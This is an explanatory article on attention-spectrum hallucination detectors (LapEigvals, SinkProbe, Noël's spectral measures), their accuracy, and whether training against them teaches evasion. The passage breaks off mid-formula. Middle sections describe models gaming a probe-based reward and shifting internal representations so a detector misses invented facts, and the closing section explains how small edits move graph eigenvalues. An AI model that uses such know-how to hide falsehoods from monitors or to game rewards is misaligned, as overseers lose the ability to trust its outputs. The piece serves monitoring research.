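# Could training teach a language model to hide from attention-spectrum hallucination detectors?

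## What is an attention-spectrum detector, and what would hiding from it mean?

An attention-spectrum detector looks for a language model's hallucinations by examining the model's internal workings. A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is factually wrong or has no support in the source material. As the model processes text, it computes attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the words before it. The detector treats these weights as a network and reduces the network to a list of numbers, its eigenvalues, which tend to differ between hallucinations and sound answers. It uses no outside sources.

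Suppose a developer has such a detector and it works fairly well. An obvious next step is to subtract the detector's score from the model's reward during training, so that an answer gets less reward when it resembles a hallucination. By the end of training, the detector flags almost nothing. The model may now invent less, or it may invent as much as before, with training having changed its wording or its weights in ways that keep the score low. A developer who watches only the detector cannot tell which of these happened.

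Researchers have begun to train models in roughly this way. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, built a system that answers questions from supplied documents and trained it with the reward R = αR_task − λH. R_task measures how much the answer overlaps with a reference answer, H is a risk score between 0 and 1 from a small network that reads the model's attention heads, and α and λ weight the two terms. With the most favourable of three models, 21 per cent of the answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier system trained only on answer overlap. Their detector is closely related to attention-spectrum detectors, but it reads the size of each head's output and computes no eigenvalues. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also built rewards from classifiers that read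 a model's internals. Some of these classifiers find invented names and details, and others grade corrections.

### From text to attention matrix

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token in its context with a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates in a series of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in research, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

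From the hidden states a head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, then converts the match scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, write this step as A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + C), where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of each, and C blocks attention to later tokens. A is the attention matrix. For a text of three tokens it might look like this, with each row showing where one token draws from:

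| | Marie | Curie | won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marie** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Curie** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **won** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each token has a value vector, which is the content it passes on when another token attends to it. The attention weights set how much each value vector contributes to the head's output. If Vᵢ is the value vector of token i, the head's output at token u is the sum of Aᵤᵢ·Vᵢ over all tokens i up to and including u. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and uses them to update the hidden states.

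In the example, "Marie" receives 0.8 of the attention from each of the two later tokens. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and the first token of a text is often one. Its sink score is the average attention it receives from the tokens that can attend to it, including itself, which here is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) presents SinkProbe, a detector that uses sink scores. The paper points out that a sink with a small value vector adds little to the head's output, however much attention it receives. The attention matrix doesn't show this because it records only the attention weights.

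### From attention matrix to spectrum

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between them. An attention matrix defines a graph in which the tokens are the points and the attention weights are the strengths of the links. The links have a direction because later tokens attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, removes the direction by averaging the two weights for each pair of tokens, W = (A + Aᵀ)/2. In the example, this gives 0.4 between "Marie" and "Curie", 0.4 between "Marie" and "won", and 0.05 between "Curie" and "won".

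The graph Laplacian is the matrix of degrees minus weights, L = D − W, where a token's degree is the sum of its link weights. A token's weight on itself cancels out. For the three tokens, the rows of L are (0.8, −0.4, −0.4), (−0.4, 0.45, −0.05) and (−0.4, −0.05, 0.45).

Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers gives another list. For certain lists, the result is the same list scaled by some factor, and that factor is called an eigenvalue. Multiplying L by (0, 1, −1) gives (0, 0.5, −0.5), so 0.5 is an eigenvalue of L. The other two are 0 and 1.2, and the three together form the spectrum of L.

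An identity connects these eigenvalues to the shape of the graph. If every token i has a number xᵢ, then xᵀLx equals the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of the pair's link weight times (xᵢ − xⱼ)². Strong links between tokens with different numbers make this sum large. One eigenvalue is always 0, because the sum is 0 when every token has the same number. If another eigenvalue is small, the tokens fall into groups with only weak links between them. The second-smallest eigenvalue, the Fiedler value, measures how close the graph is to splitting. If "won" attended only to itself, it would lose its links to the other two tokens, and the Fiedler value would drop from 0.5 to 0.

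*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) associates low Fiedler values with hallucination, on the view that a bottleneck in the graph keeps information from travelling across the whole text. But when Noël fed models factually wrong statements, the Fiedler value of the last layer rose slightly in GPT-2 and fell sharply in Qwen2.5-7B. No eigenvalue indicates falsehood by itself, so a developer has to fit the detector to each model. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) used the same kind of graph to tell valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. Other designs keep the direction of the links or use the spectrum of a different matrix. Viganò and colleagues, for example, use one that describes how a head turns value vectors into its output.

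### Probes and their error rates

A model with a thousand heads yields a thousand spectra for a single answer. Detectors usually combine them into one score with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the answer, such as whether it is false, from the model's internal quantities. The probe in LapEigvals, the method from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fitted coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the coefficients requires labeled answers, and in that work another language model supplied the labels. The probe captures a correlation in the answers of one model at one stage of its training. Further training changes the model, so the correlation may not hold afterward.

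AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random false answer higher than a random true one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Jia and colleagues' detector reached 0.76. To raise alarms, a developer must also choose a score threshold, which affects three other measures of performance. Recall is the share of false answers that set off an alarm, the false-positive rate is the share of true answers that do, and precision is the share of alarms set off by false answers.

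AUROC alone doesn't show how well a detector works at a particular threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives results for one deception probe at three thresholds. The answers it checked were computer programs, some of which cheated on their tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 at all three thresholds. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming that one program in ten cheats.

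| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 10% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 64% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 37% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 20% |

At the strictest threshold, the probe misses 87 per cent of cheating programs, and at the loosest, four in five of its alarms are false. Wong and colleagues had chosen the thresholds on other data, where they produced false-positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, so an error rate that a developer thinks is fixed can change on new material. Both kinds of error matter more once the score is used in training, because missed cheats let the model keep cheating in ways the probe doesn't detect, and false alarms punish good answers.

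### Two ways to train against a detector

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example prompts paired with good answers. At each token of an answer, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training loss is large when the token in the example had a low probability, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. A developer can add the detector's score to the loss as another term. Because the detector is a formula applied to attention weights, the algorithm can then calculate which parameter changes would lower the score. *MHSA* (2026) describes a loss of this type for models that handle images and text. It uses a detector's output to train a separate corrector network, which alters attention patterns until the detector classifies them as free of hallucination. Other loss terms keep the alterations small and protect the quality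 of the output.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model generates its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. Wong and colleagues, working with the small model Qwen3-4B, drew 16 answers to each prompt and judged each answer against the others. The detector usually enters the reward as a penalty, like the term λH used by Jia and colleagues. Developers often add KL regularisation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. This limits how far the model's writing can move from the reference model's but does not directly limit its attention weights.

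### What the training can produce

A developer might train a model to write one-paragraph biographies and penalize it based on a detector's score, hoping to reduce false statements. If this works, the model, when asked about Nelson Mandela, would say he became president in 1994 and leave out a graduation date it would previously have made up.

Wong and colleagues distinguish two forms of evasion. In semantic evasion, the text changes to exploit errors the detector already made. For example, if the detector has always caught invented prizes but missed invented dates, the model replaces a made-up prize in a biography of Mandela with a made-up date. In representation evasion, the model's internal quantities change so that the detector misclassifies text it would previously have classified correctly. The made-up prize stays in the biography, but the detector now gives it a low score instead of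 a high one. With an attention-spectrum detector, this would mean that the attention weights had shifted until the eigenvalues of a false answer resembled those of a true one. Wong and colleagues consider representation evasion more worrying because other tools that rely on the model's internals may fail along with the detector, with no sign of this in the text.

They measure this with representation drift, which is the detector's score on a text processed by the trained model minus its score on the same text processed by the frozen base model, a copy from before training. If the sentence about the prize scores 0.9 in the frozen copy and 0.2 in the trained model, the drift is −0.7. For the made-up date, which the detector missed from the start, both scores are low and the drift is near zero.

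Training can also damage the model's general ability. The detector then flags nothing because the biography contains only the remark that Mandela was a leader, which teaches the reader nothing. Such a model makes fewer false statements, so a developer who counted only those would consider the training a success. These outcomes can occur in the same training run. For instance, a model might become more careful about prizes but start inventing dates.

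None of these results requires the model to plan to hide, or even to know that a detector exists. In supervised fine-tuning with a detector term, the algorithm changes the parameters in whatever way most readily lowers the detector's score. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers vary by chance, and training makes the ones with smaller penalties more common.

Some of the programming runs of Wong and colleagues show a crude form of this process. Their penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. About 250 training steps into one run, most answers in a group were earning negative rewards, and nearly all the alarms were false. The probe did not flag a few useless answers, which therefore scored better than the failed attempts it did flag. Training favoured these answers, and the model soon wrote little else. One was a program that returned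 its input unchanged. It had a probe score of 0.03 and kept a reward of 0.45 for being valid code. Only about ten of 670 runs collapsed in this way, but 40 per cent of those with the heaviest proportional penalty did. The same selection would favour a false biography whose attention weights happened to give harmless-looking eigenvalues, provided that such biographies appeared among the model's samples.

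## What do these detectors measure, and how well do they work?

Attention-spectrum detectors measure different things, so what a false answer would need to pass one depends on its design. In LapEigvals, an eigenvalue compares the attention a token receives with the attention it gives itself. In Noël's detectors, the eigenvalues describe how strongly attention connects the tokens of a text. Both designs can tell false answers from true ones well above chance, often with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of this accuracy may come from properties other than truth, such as answer length.

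### From attention weights to a LapEigvals score

LapEigvals starts with each head's attention matrix A, which covers the question and answer together. Each row of A sums to 1, but column sums vary. A column's sum is the total attention that one token receives. Binkowski and colleagues divide this total by the number of tokens that attend to that token, including itself, and call the result the token's out-degree. It is the same average as the sink score. Without the division, early tokens would have high out-degrees just because many tokens come after them.

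The method then places the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and subtracts the attention matrix, so that L = D − A. Here is the calculation for a text of four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention from token 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attention from token 2** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attention from token 3** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Attention from token 4** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
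| **Degree (sink score)** | 0.675 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Attention to itself** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Eigenvalue** | −0.325 | 0.133 | 0 | 0 |

The first column sums to 2.7, an average of 0.675 over four tokens. Subtracting the first token's attention to itself, which is 1, gives −0.325. The second column sums to 1, an average of 0.333 over three tokens. Subtracting the second token's attention to itself, which is 0.2, gives 0.133.

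These differences are the diagonal entries of L. They are also its eigenvalues, for a simple reason. No token attends to a later one, so every entry of L above the diagonal is 0, and mathematicians call such a matrix triangular. A number λ is an eigenvalue of L when the determinant of L − λI is 0, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which here is (−0.325 − λ)(0.133 − λ)(0 − λ)(0 − λ). This product is 0 only when λ equals one of the diagonal entries of L. For any text and any head, then,

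λᵢ = sᵢ − Aᵢᵢ,

where sᵢ is the sink score of token i and Aᵢᵢ is its attention to itself. A computer can find the whole spectrum by averaging columns and subtracting.

Under this formula, the first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is its sink score minus 1, which is never above 0. The last token has no tokens after it, so its sink score equals its attention to itself and its eigenvalue is always 0. This Laplacian can have negative eigenvalues, unlike an ordinary graph Laplacian, because its degrees are averages rather than sums.

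LapEigvals next sorts the eigenvalues of each head and keeps the k largest. With k = 2, the example gives 0.133 and 0. The method joins the values from all heads and layers into one list. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so its list has 102,400 numbers when k is 100. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the list to 512 numbers, each a weighted sum of the originals, while keeping as much of the variation between answers as possible. A logistic regression then computes the score from these 512 numbers. Because PCA and the regression both use weighted sums, the score depends on a single weighted sum of the sorted eigenvalues.

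This sum loses much of the information in the attention matrix. Suppose the third token in the example gave 0.4 to the first token and 0.5 to the second, and the fourth gave them 0.5 and 0.3. The column totals and the diagonal would not change, so neither would the four eigenvalues, even though the third and fourth tokens would draw on the first two in different proportions. Sorting the eigenvalues also discards the tokens' positions, so the probe's input for a head might include an eigenvalue of 0.133 but not which token it belongs to.

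Binkowski and colleagues designed LapEigvals because they suspected that hallucinations come with bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Small eigenvalues indicate bottlenecks in an undirected graph, but LapEigvals uses a triangular matrix, whose eigenvalues don't have that meaning. The support for the method is therefore only experimental. In an early check on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest eigenvalues differed between correct and incorrect answers by a statistically significant amount in 91 per cent of the heads. This is evidence that the difference is widespread, but it may be small, since even a slight difference can be statistically significant with thousands of questions.

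### Sink scores without the subtraction

If each eigenvalue is a sink score minus the token's attention to itself, a detector might do as well with the sink score alone. SinkProbe tests this by sorting each head's sink scores, keeping the k largest, joining them across heads and layers, and fitting a logistic regression. In the four-token example with k = 2, it would keep 0.675 and 0.333. LapEigvals drops the first token, the strongest sink in the text, because subtracting its full attention to itself puts it last in the ranking.

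In the SinkProbe paper, Binkowski and colleagues compared the two methods and five others on four models and seven datasets. SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896 and was the highest in 23 of the 28 combinations. In 21 of those 23, its lead over the next-best method was less than 2 per cent, which is often less than the variation between repeated fits on different parts of the data. It trailed by the most on university-level word problems with Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored 0.757, compared with 0.809 for a probe using only the tokens' attention to themselves. The results support sink scores more as a simple substitute for eigenvalues than as a large improvement on them.

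A few dozen attention averages can be enough to determine whether the detector raises an alarm. Binkowski and colleagues refitted the probe with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and it performed about as well with 1 to 4 per cent of its inputs. For Llama-3.2-3B, ten sink scores per head make 6,720 inputs. The sparse probe kept 38 of them for grade-school arithmetic and 204 for factual questions from the NQ-Open dataset. A different measure of importance spread it over more inputs, though the top ones were largely the same.

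The strongest sink in a head is almost always in the prompt, usually a marker that opens the text. From the third-strongest sink onwards, a growing share are in the generated answer, especially in arithmetic. SinkProbe improves noticeably as k rises from 2 to 5, so these weaker sinks seem to carry part of the signal. Binkowski and colleagues found that the probe gives more weight to sinks with large value vectors. They did not alter any sinks to see whether hallucinations changed, and they describe the link as a correlation.

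### Detectors that make the graph symmetric

Noël first averages A with its transpose, which puts each link on both sides of the diagonal. The Laplacian is then no longer triangular, so its eigenvalues can't be read off the diagonal and have to be computed numerically. For the four-token example, they are 0, 0.521, 0.85 and 1.229, whereas LapEigvals gives −0.325, 0.133, 0 and 0 for the same attention weights. A statement about "the spectrum" of an attention matrix is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which Laplacian was used.

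Noël also first merges the heads of a layer into a single graph. The formula weights each head by its total attention, but every row of every head sums to 1, so the weights are equal and the merged graph is a plain average. A change in one head can therefore cancel an opposite change in another. LapEigvals keeps every head separate.

The detectors compute four measures from each layer's graph. The table uses the definitions from *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, in which Noël applied the measures to models that call outside software tools. N is the number of tokens, λ₂ and λ_N are the second-smallest and largest eigenvalues, and X holds the tokens' hidden states.

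| Measure | Definition | Uses hidden states? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | λ₂ | No |
| Smoothness | 1 − Tr(XᵀLX) / (λ_N‖X‖²) | Yes |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pₘ log pₘ | Yes |
| High-frequency energy ratio | sum of pₘ for m > N/2 | Yes |

In the four-token example, the Fiedler value is 0.521. Smoothness is high when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states. Suppose each hidden state is a single number. If all four are 1, smoothness is 1. If the fourth token's state changes to −1, smoothness falls to 0.63, because that token has the weakest links. If only the first token's state changes to −1, smoothness falls further, to 0.31, because that token has the strongest links.

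The other two measures use the shares pₘ, which are based on the eigenvectors of L. Each eigenvector is a pattern of one number per token that L only rescales, by its eigenvalue. Patterns with small eigenvalues change little between strongly linked tokens, and those with large eigenvalues change abruptly. Noël splits the hidden states into these patterns, much as an engineer splits a sound into low and high frequencies, and pₘ is the share of the total energy in pattern m. Spectral entropy is low when a few patterns hold most of the energy and high when the energy is spread out. The high-frequency energy ratio is the share held by the half of the patterns with the larger eigenvalues.

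Only the Fiedler value, then, depends on attention alone. A change in hidden states can move the other three while every attention weight in that layer stays the same. They also take more computation than the LapEigvals features. The number of steps needed to find all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the text's length, though an approximation that finds only the needed eigenvalues adds about 10 to 50 milliseconds for texts under 200 tokens, according to *Spectral Guardrails*.

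### Accuracy on question-answering datasets

To test LapEigvals, Binkowski and colleagues had three small open models answer questions from six datasets. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, judged whether each answer was a hallucination. The AUROCs on answers held back from the fitting were:

| Dataset | Type of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
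| HaluEval | Questions for testing hallucination | 0.874 | 0.828 | 0.836 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.777 |
| NQ-Open | General factual questions | 0.827 | 0.693 | 0.826 |
| SQuADv2 | Reading comprehension | 0.791 | 0.757 | 0.795 |

A true answer still scores higher than a false one in about one pair out of nine at the best of these values, 0.889, and in almost one pair out of three at the worst, 0.693. The table may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers tried five values of k and reported the most effective one.

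A probe fitted to the eigenvalues of A, without the degrees, shows how much the degrees contribute. A is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are the tokens' attention to themselves. This probe scored 0.843 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.889 for LapEigvals, but did marginally better on TruthfulQA, with 0.833 against 0.829. Much of the signal is therefore in the tokens' attention to themselves, and including the attention they receive usually raises the score by a few hundredths.

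LapEigvals performed similarly with four different prompts for the TriviaQA questions, with AUROCs from 0.882 to 0.895. In every model, using all layers worked better than using the best single layer. When a probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its performance dropped about as much as that of similar methods, with particularly poor results on TruthfulQA. A probe also works only on models with the same number of layers and heads as the model it was trained on, and each text must have at least k tokens.

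Later tests of LapEigvals gave somewhat lower figures. In the SinkProbe experiments, which averaged over five splits of the data, it scored 0.787 on NQ-Open and 0.757 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, down from 0.827 and 0.829. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and its results varied widely between splits. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LapEigvals on another model, Mistral-7B, and on other tasks. It scored 0.729 on questions about films, 0.741 on a test of gender bias in pronoun resolution, and 0.736 on mathematics. Simple probes on hidden states did better on all three. The different model and tasks rule out a direct comparison with the original table, but a developer choosing a detector for a new task would be wiser to expect an AUROC near 0.75 than near 0.89.

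### High recall and its price

Noël's first detector used a single number, the Fiedler value of the last layer, with a separate threshold for each subject. It classified 71 of 80 statements correctly (88.75 per cent). Since 50 of the statements were true, a detector that labelled everything true would have scored 62.5 per cent. The sample is small, and the results depended heavily on the kind of error. Contradictions such as "Shakespeare was born after he died" disturbed the spectrum strongly. Ordinary factual errors left most of the measures within the range Noël had found for true statements. An invented date in a biography is more like an ordinary factual error than a contradiction.

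In the larger tool-calling experiments, Noël gave three models 1,000 requests each and looked for calls that were well formed but wrong, such as calls to functions the model had made up. Llama-3.1-8B made 217 wrong calls, and Noël caught 213 of them using the smoothness of one layer. *Spectral Guardrails* presents this 98.2 per cent recall as near-perfect detection and describes the model's failures as "spectrally catastrophic".

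The precision at that threshold was 23.6 per cent. To catch 213 wrong calls, the detector flagged about 900 of the 1,000, including nearly nine in ten of the correct ones. Flagging every call would have given a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 21.7 per cent. The AUROC was 0.541, so smoothness in this layer hardly separated correct calls from wrong ones. A single feature for Mistral-7B had the same weakness. It caught 94.7 per cent of wrong calls with a precision of 22 per cent, when 20.7 per cent of all calls were wrong.

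Combinations of features did much better. Five features together gave an AUROC of 0.900 for Mistral-7B, with 82.1 per cent recall and 60.5 per cent precision. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial requests, where 61.3 per cent of calls were wrong, three features caught 86.1 per cent of the wrong calls with 81 per cent precision. These results are useful, but they depend on which features are chosen, and four measures in each of 32 layers give 128 features and more than 260 million sets of five. Noël calls the method training-free because it fits no coefficients, but someone still has to choose the features, the direction of each comparison and the thresholds. The paper recommends using 50 to 100 labelled calls to set the thresholds in each new setting. A combination that does well on so few examples may do worse on later ones.

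Noël and Binkowski's group also got different results for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Noël found that detection got worse as temperature rose, while Binkowski's group found that LapEigvals got better. Both findings may be right, since the tasks and features differ. But a developer could not assume that a detector tested at one temperature would work at another. This matters for reinforcement learning, which needs some randomness to produce varied answers.

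### The effect of answer length

A detector can have a high AUROC without responding to falsehood if false answers differ from true ones in some other way. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) examined one such difference, answer length, in *Self-Attention as Transport*. In the version of HaluEval they used, short answers are almost never hallucinated and long ones almost always are. Counting tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on that dataset, 0.74 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

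Attention spectra vary with text length even when a head behaves the same way. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. In a four-token text, the first token receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the four tokens' attention, so its sink score, the average, is 0.52. In an eight-token text, its score is 0.34. A probe could use this difference to tell long texts from short ones, and it would then appear to detect hallucinations on a dataset where long answers are usually false. Dividing by the number of attending tokens, as LapEigvals and SinkProbe do, doesn't remove the effect, because later tokens spread their attention over more tokens.

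Dahlem and colleagues corrected for length by grouping answers of similar length and removing any remaining linear relation between length and score within each group. They then averaged the groups' AUROCs, giving more weight to groups with more pairs of true and false answers. This lowered the AUROCs they studied by up to 0.28, but in many cases the corrected AUROCs were still better than chance. Their strongest attention measures kept AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 on the smaller models, and 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval for newer models up to Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, all the methods they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.57 after the correction.

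The loss of 0.28 cannot be subtracted from the LapEigvals figures, because Dahlem and colleagues did not run LapEigvals. They also fed the models answers that came with the datasets, whereas Binkowski and colleagues let the models write their own, and the link between length and falsehood may be weaker in those answers. LapEigvals and SinkProbe have no published results with length held constant, so their AUROCs don't show how much of their signal comes from length. This matters to a developer who wants to use the score as a penalty, because a model can change the length of its answers far more easily than their truth.

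Conductance, one of the measures, is low when a graph has a bottleneck and high when attention spreads widely. In the length-corrected results, hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu, so a threshold set on one dataset would tend to flag the wrong answers on the other. Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to choose whether high or low values indicated hallucination before computing each AUROC. Their figures therefore show how much signal a measure contains, but a working detector would first need labelled examples from its own subject area.

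### What a symmetric spectrum leaves out

The same paper contains a theorem about information that some spectra lack. It applies to a rescaled attention matrix, M, in which each attention weight is divided by the square root of its column's total. M must be square, as in self-attention. The theorem covers measures that use only the singular values of M (the factors by which M stretches lists of numbers along its main directions) and measures that use only the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2. Any such measure gives the same result for M and for its transpose, in which every link runs the opposite way. Dahlem and colleagues call this orientation blindness. The measures can still reflect how lopsided the links are, but not which way they run.

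The theorem does not cover LapEigvals as Binkowski and colleagues published it, although Dahlem and colleagues list it among the affected detectors. Dahlem and colleagues say its features come from symmetrised spectra, but the published method does not symmetrise anything. If we reverse every link in the four-token example and recompute the degrees, the eigenvalues change from −0.325, 0.133, 0 and 0 to 0, 0.3, 0.233 and 0.15, whereas a measure that the theorem covers would stay the same.

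Noël's Fiedler value ignores direction because (A + Aᵀ)/2 is the same matrix whether one starts from A or from Aᵀ. Different attention patterns can therefore have the same spectrum, even though the fully reversed graph never occurs in the models at issue, where later tokens always attend to earlier ones. Suppose that in a three-token text, the second and third tokens each give half their attention to the first and the other half to themselves, so the first token supplies information to the other two. In another three-token text, the first two tokens attend only to themselves and the third splits its attention evenly between them, so it collects information from both. Symmetrising turns each pattern into a graph with two links of strength 0.25 that meet at one token, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in both cases.

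It is unclear how much this hurts detection in practice. Dahlem and colleagues added a measure of lopsidedness to a probe that already used symmetric measures. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, length-corrected AUROC rose by 0.012 on average, with clear gains in five. Their added measure records only the amount of lopsidedness, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a measure of direction would add.

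### Newer designs

Some recent detectors try to keep more of the information that a list of eigenvalues discards. Viganò and colleagues address a distortion caused by sinks. If every token attends only to the first one, a head passes the same value vector to every position and transmits no differences between tokens. Yet its attention matrix has one large singular value, which grows with the length of the text and can make the head look active. Viganò and colleagues reweight the tokens by the attention each one receives, so that the largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to what all positions have in common. The other eigenvalues measure how well the head preserves differences between tokens.

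The paper combines this spectrum with the model's own word probabilities into an uncertainty score that needs no labelled answers. It rates the score by how much the remaining answers improve when a user discards the most uncertain ones first, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. For summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the rating averaged 0.507, compared with 0.410 for the same formula with a Laplacian-based signal. On question answering, the averages were 0.383 and 0.328, both lower than the 0.421 for a method that compares ten sampled answers. The advantage therefore appears mainly in longer texts.

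Frasca and colleagues avoid eigenvalues altogether. Their detector, CHARM, is a graph neural network, a model that learns from points and links directly. Each token starts with a list of features, including its attention to itself in every head and, optionally, its hidden state. It then receives messages from the tokens it attends to, which the network computes from both tokens' features and the attention weights between them. The network combines the updated tokens into a score for the whole answer, or scores each token separately. Because it learns which patterns of links matter, it can use arrangements that leave the column averages and the diagonal unchanged. On Mistral-7B it compared with other detectors as follows:

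| Dataset | LapEigvals | Best hidden-state probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.729 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Pronouns and gender bias | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Mathematics | 0.736 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

When CHARM used hidden states as well as attention, it had a higher AUROC than LapEigvals and the hidden-state probes on all three datasets. With attention alone, it scored lower than LapEigvals on the pronoun test, so access to the full graph does not guarantee a better result. Removing the links and leaving only the token features lowered its AUROC from 0.754 to 0.708 on news summaries, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on mathematics.

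CHARM's extra capacity did not make it reliable on unfamiliar tasks. When Frasca and colleagues trained it to find false passages in answers about documents and tested it on news summaries, its AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.754 when it was trained on summaries. When they trained it on summaries and tested it on answers, its AUROC was 0.655, compared with 0.748 when it was trained on answers. In both cases, only the task changed between training and testing, and CHARM analyzed the attention of the same language model throughout.

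## How do changes to a graph's edges move its eigenvalues?

Small changes to a graph's edges move its eigenvalues by predictable amounts. For a symmetric Laplacian, a short formula approximates the movement and an inequality limits it. Researchers have used such results to attack graph-learning models with small edits that do a lot of damage. These attacks show that a spectrum is easy to move, but they were meant to change the model's output. A language model hiding from a detector would have to move its eigenvalues without changing its answers.

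### Why small edits mislead graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions from a graph's nodes (its points) and edges (the links between them). Researchers often test such networks on Cora, a collection of about 2,700 scientific papers and the citations between them. The network is given the subjects of a few papers and predicts the subjects of the rest.

Each layer of the network mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours. Suppose each paper has a single feature, positive for biology and negative for physics, and a layer averages this feature over a paper's neighbours. A biology paper with two neighbours at +1 gets an average of +1. If an attacker adds three citations to physics papers at −1, the average falls to −0.2 and the network gets the subject wrong, even though the paper's text hasn't changed. The next layer passes the error on to the paper's neighbours.

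Adding or removing a few edges can push a network's accuracy below that of one that ignores edges (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025, *EvA*). Attackers usually limit how many edges they change, to 5 per cent for example, so that the changes are hard to notice. Some edit the graph after training to mislead a finished network. Others edit it before training so that the network learns from altered data, an attack called poisoning.

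Good edits are hard to find because a graph has many pairs of nodes to link or unlink (about 3.7 million in Cora), and the effect of each edit depends on the neural network's parameters, which the attacker may not know. The spectrum depends only on the graph, so an attacker can target it without knowing those parameters. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (Lin, Blaser and Wang, 2022) explains why it is a sensible target for the graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used design. A GCN layer in effect splits the features into parts, one along each eigenvector of the Laplacian, multiplies each part by about 1 − λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, and adds the results. If an edit raises an eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.4, the layer keeps about 60 per cent of that part instead of 90 per cent, whatever parameters the network has learned.

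The effect of a shift in an eigenvalue λ depends on how steeply the multiplier changes with λ. *Convex--Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares the slopes of two multipliers. For 1 − λ/2, the slope has size 0.5 everywhere. For a multiplier proportional to λ², the slope shrinks to 0 as λ approaches 0, so small eigenvalues can shift with little effect on the output. The same reasoning applies to a probe that takes eigenvalues as input, where the slope for each eigenvalue is its coefficient.

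### The first-order rule

Let u be an eigenvector of a symmetric Laplacian L, scaled to length 1, and let λ be its eigenvalue, so that Lu = λu. A small change ΔL in the matrix changes the eigenvalue by Δλ and the eigenvector by Δu:

(L + ΔL)(u + Δu) = (λ + Δλ)(u + Δu).

Multiplying out, cancelling Lu against λu and dropping the products of two small changes leaves

LΔu + ΔL·u = λΔu + Δλ·u.

The next step is to multiply both sides by uᵀ from the left. Because L is symmetric, uᵀL equals λuᵀ, so the two terms containing Δu cancel. Because u has length 1, uᵀu is 1. The result is

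Δλ ≈ uᵀ·ΔL·u.

If the weight between nodes i and j changes by δ, then ΔL has δ in the diagonal entries for i and j, −δ in the two entries that link them, and 0 everywhere else. For the k-th eigenvalue, with u as its eigenvector, the formula becomes

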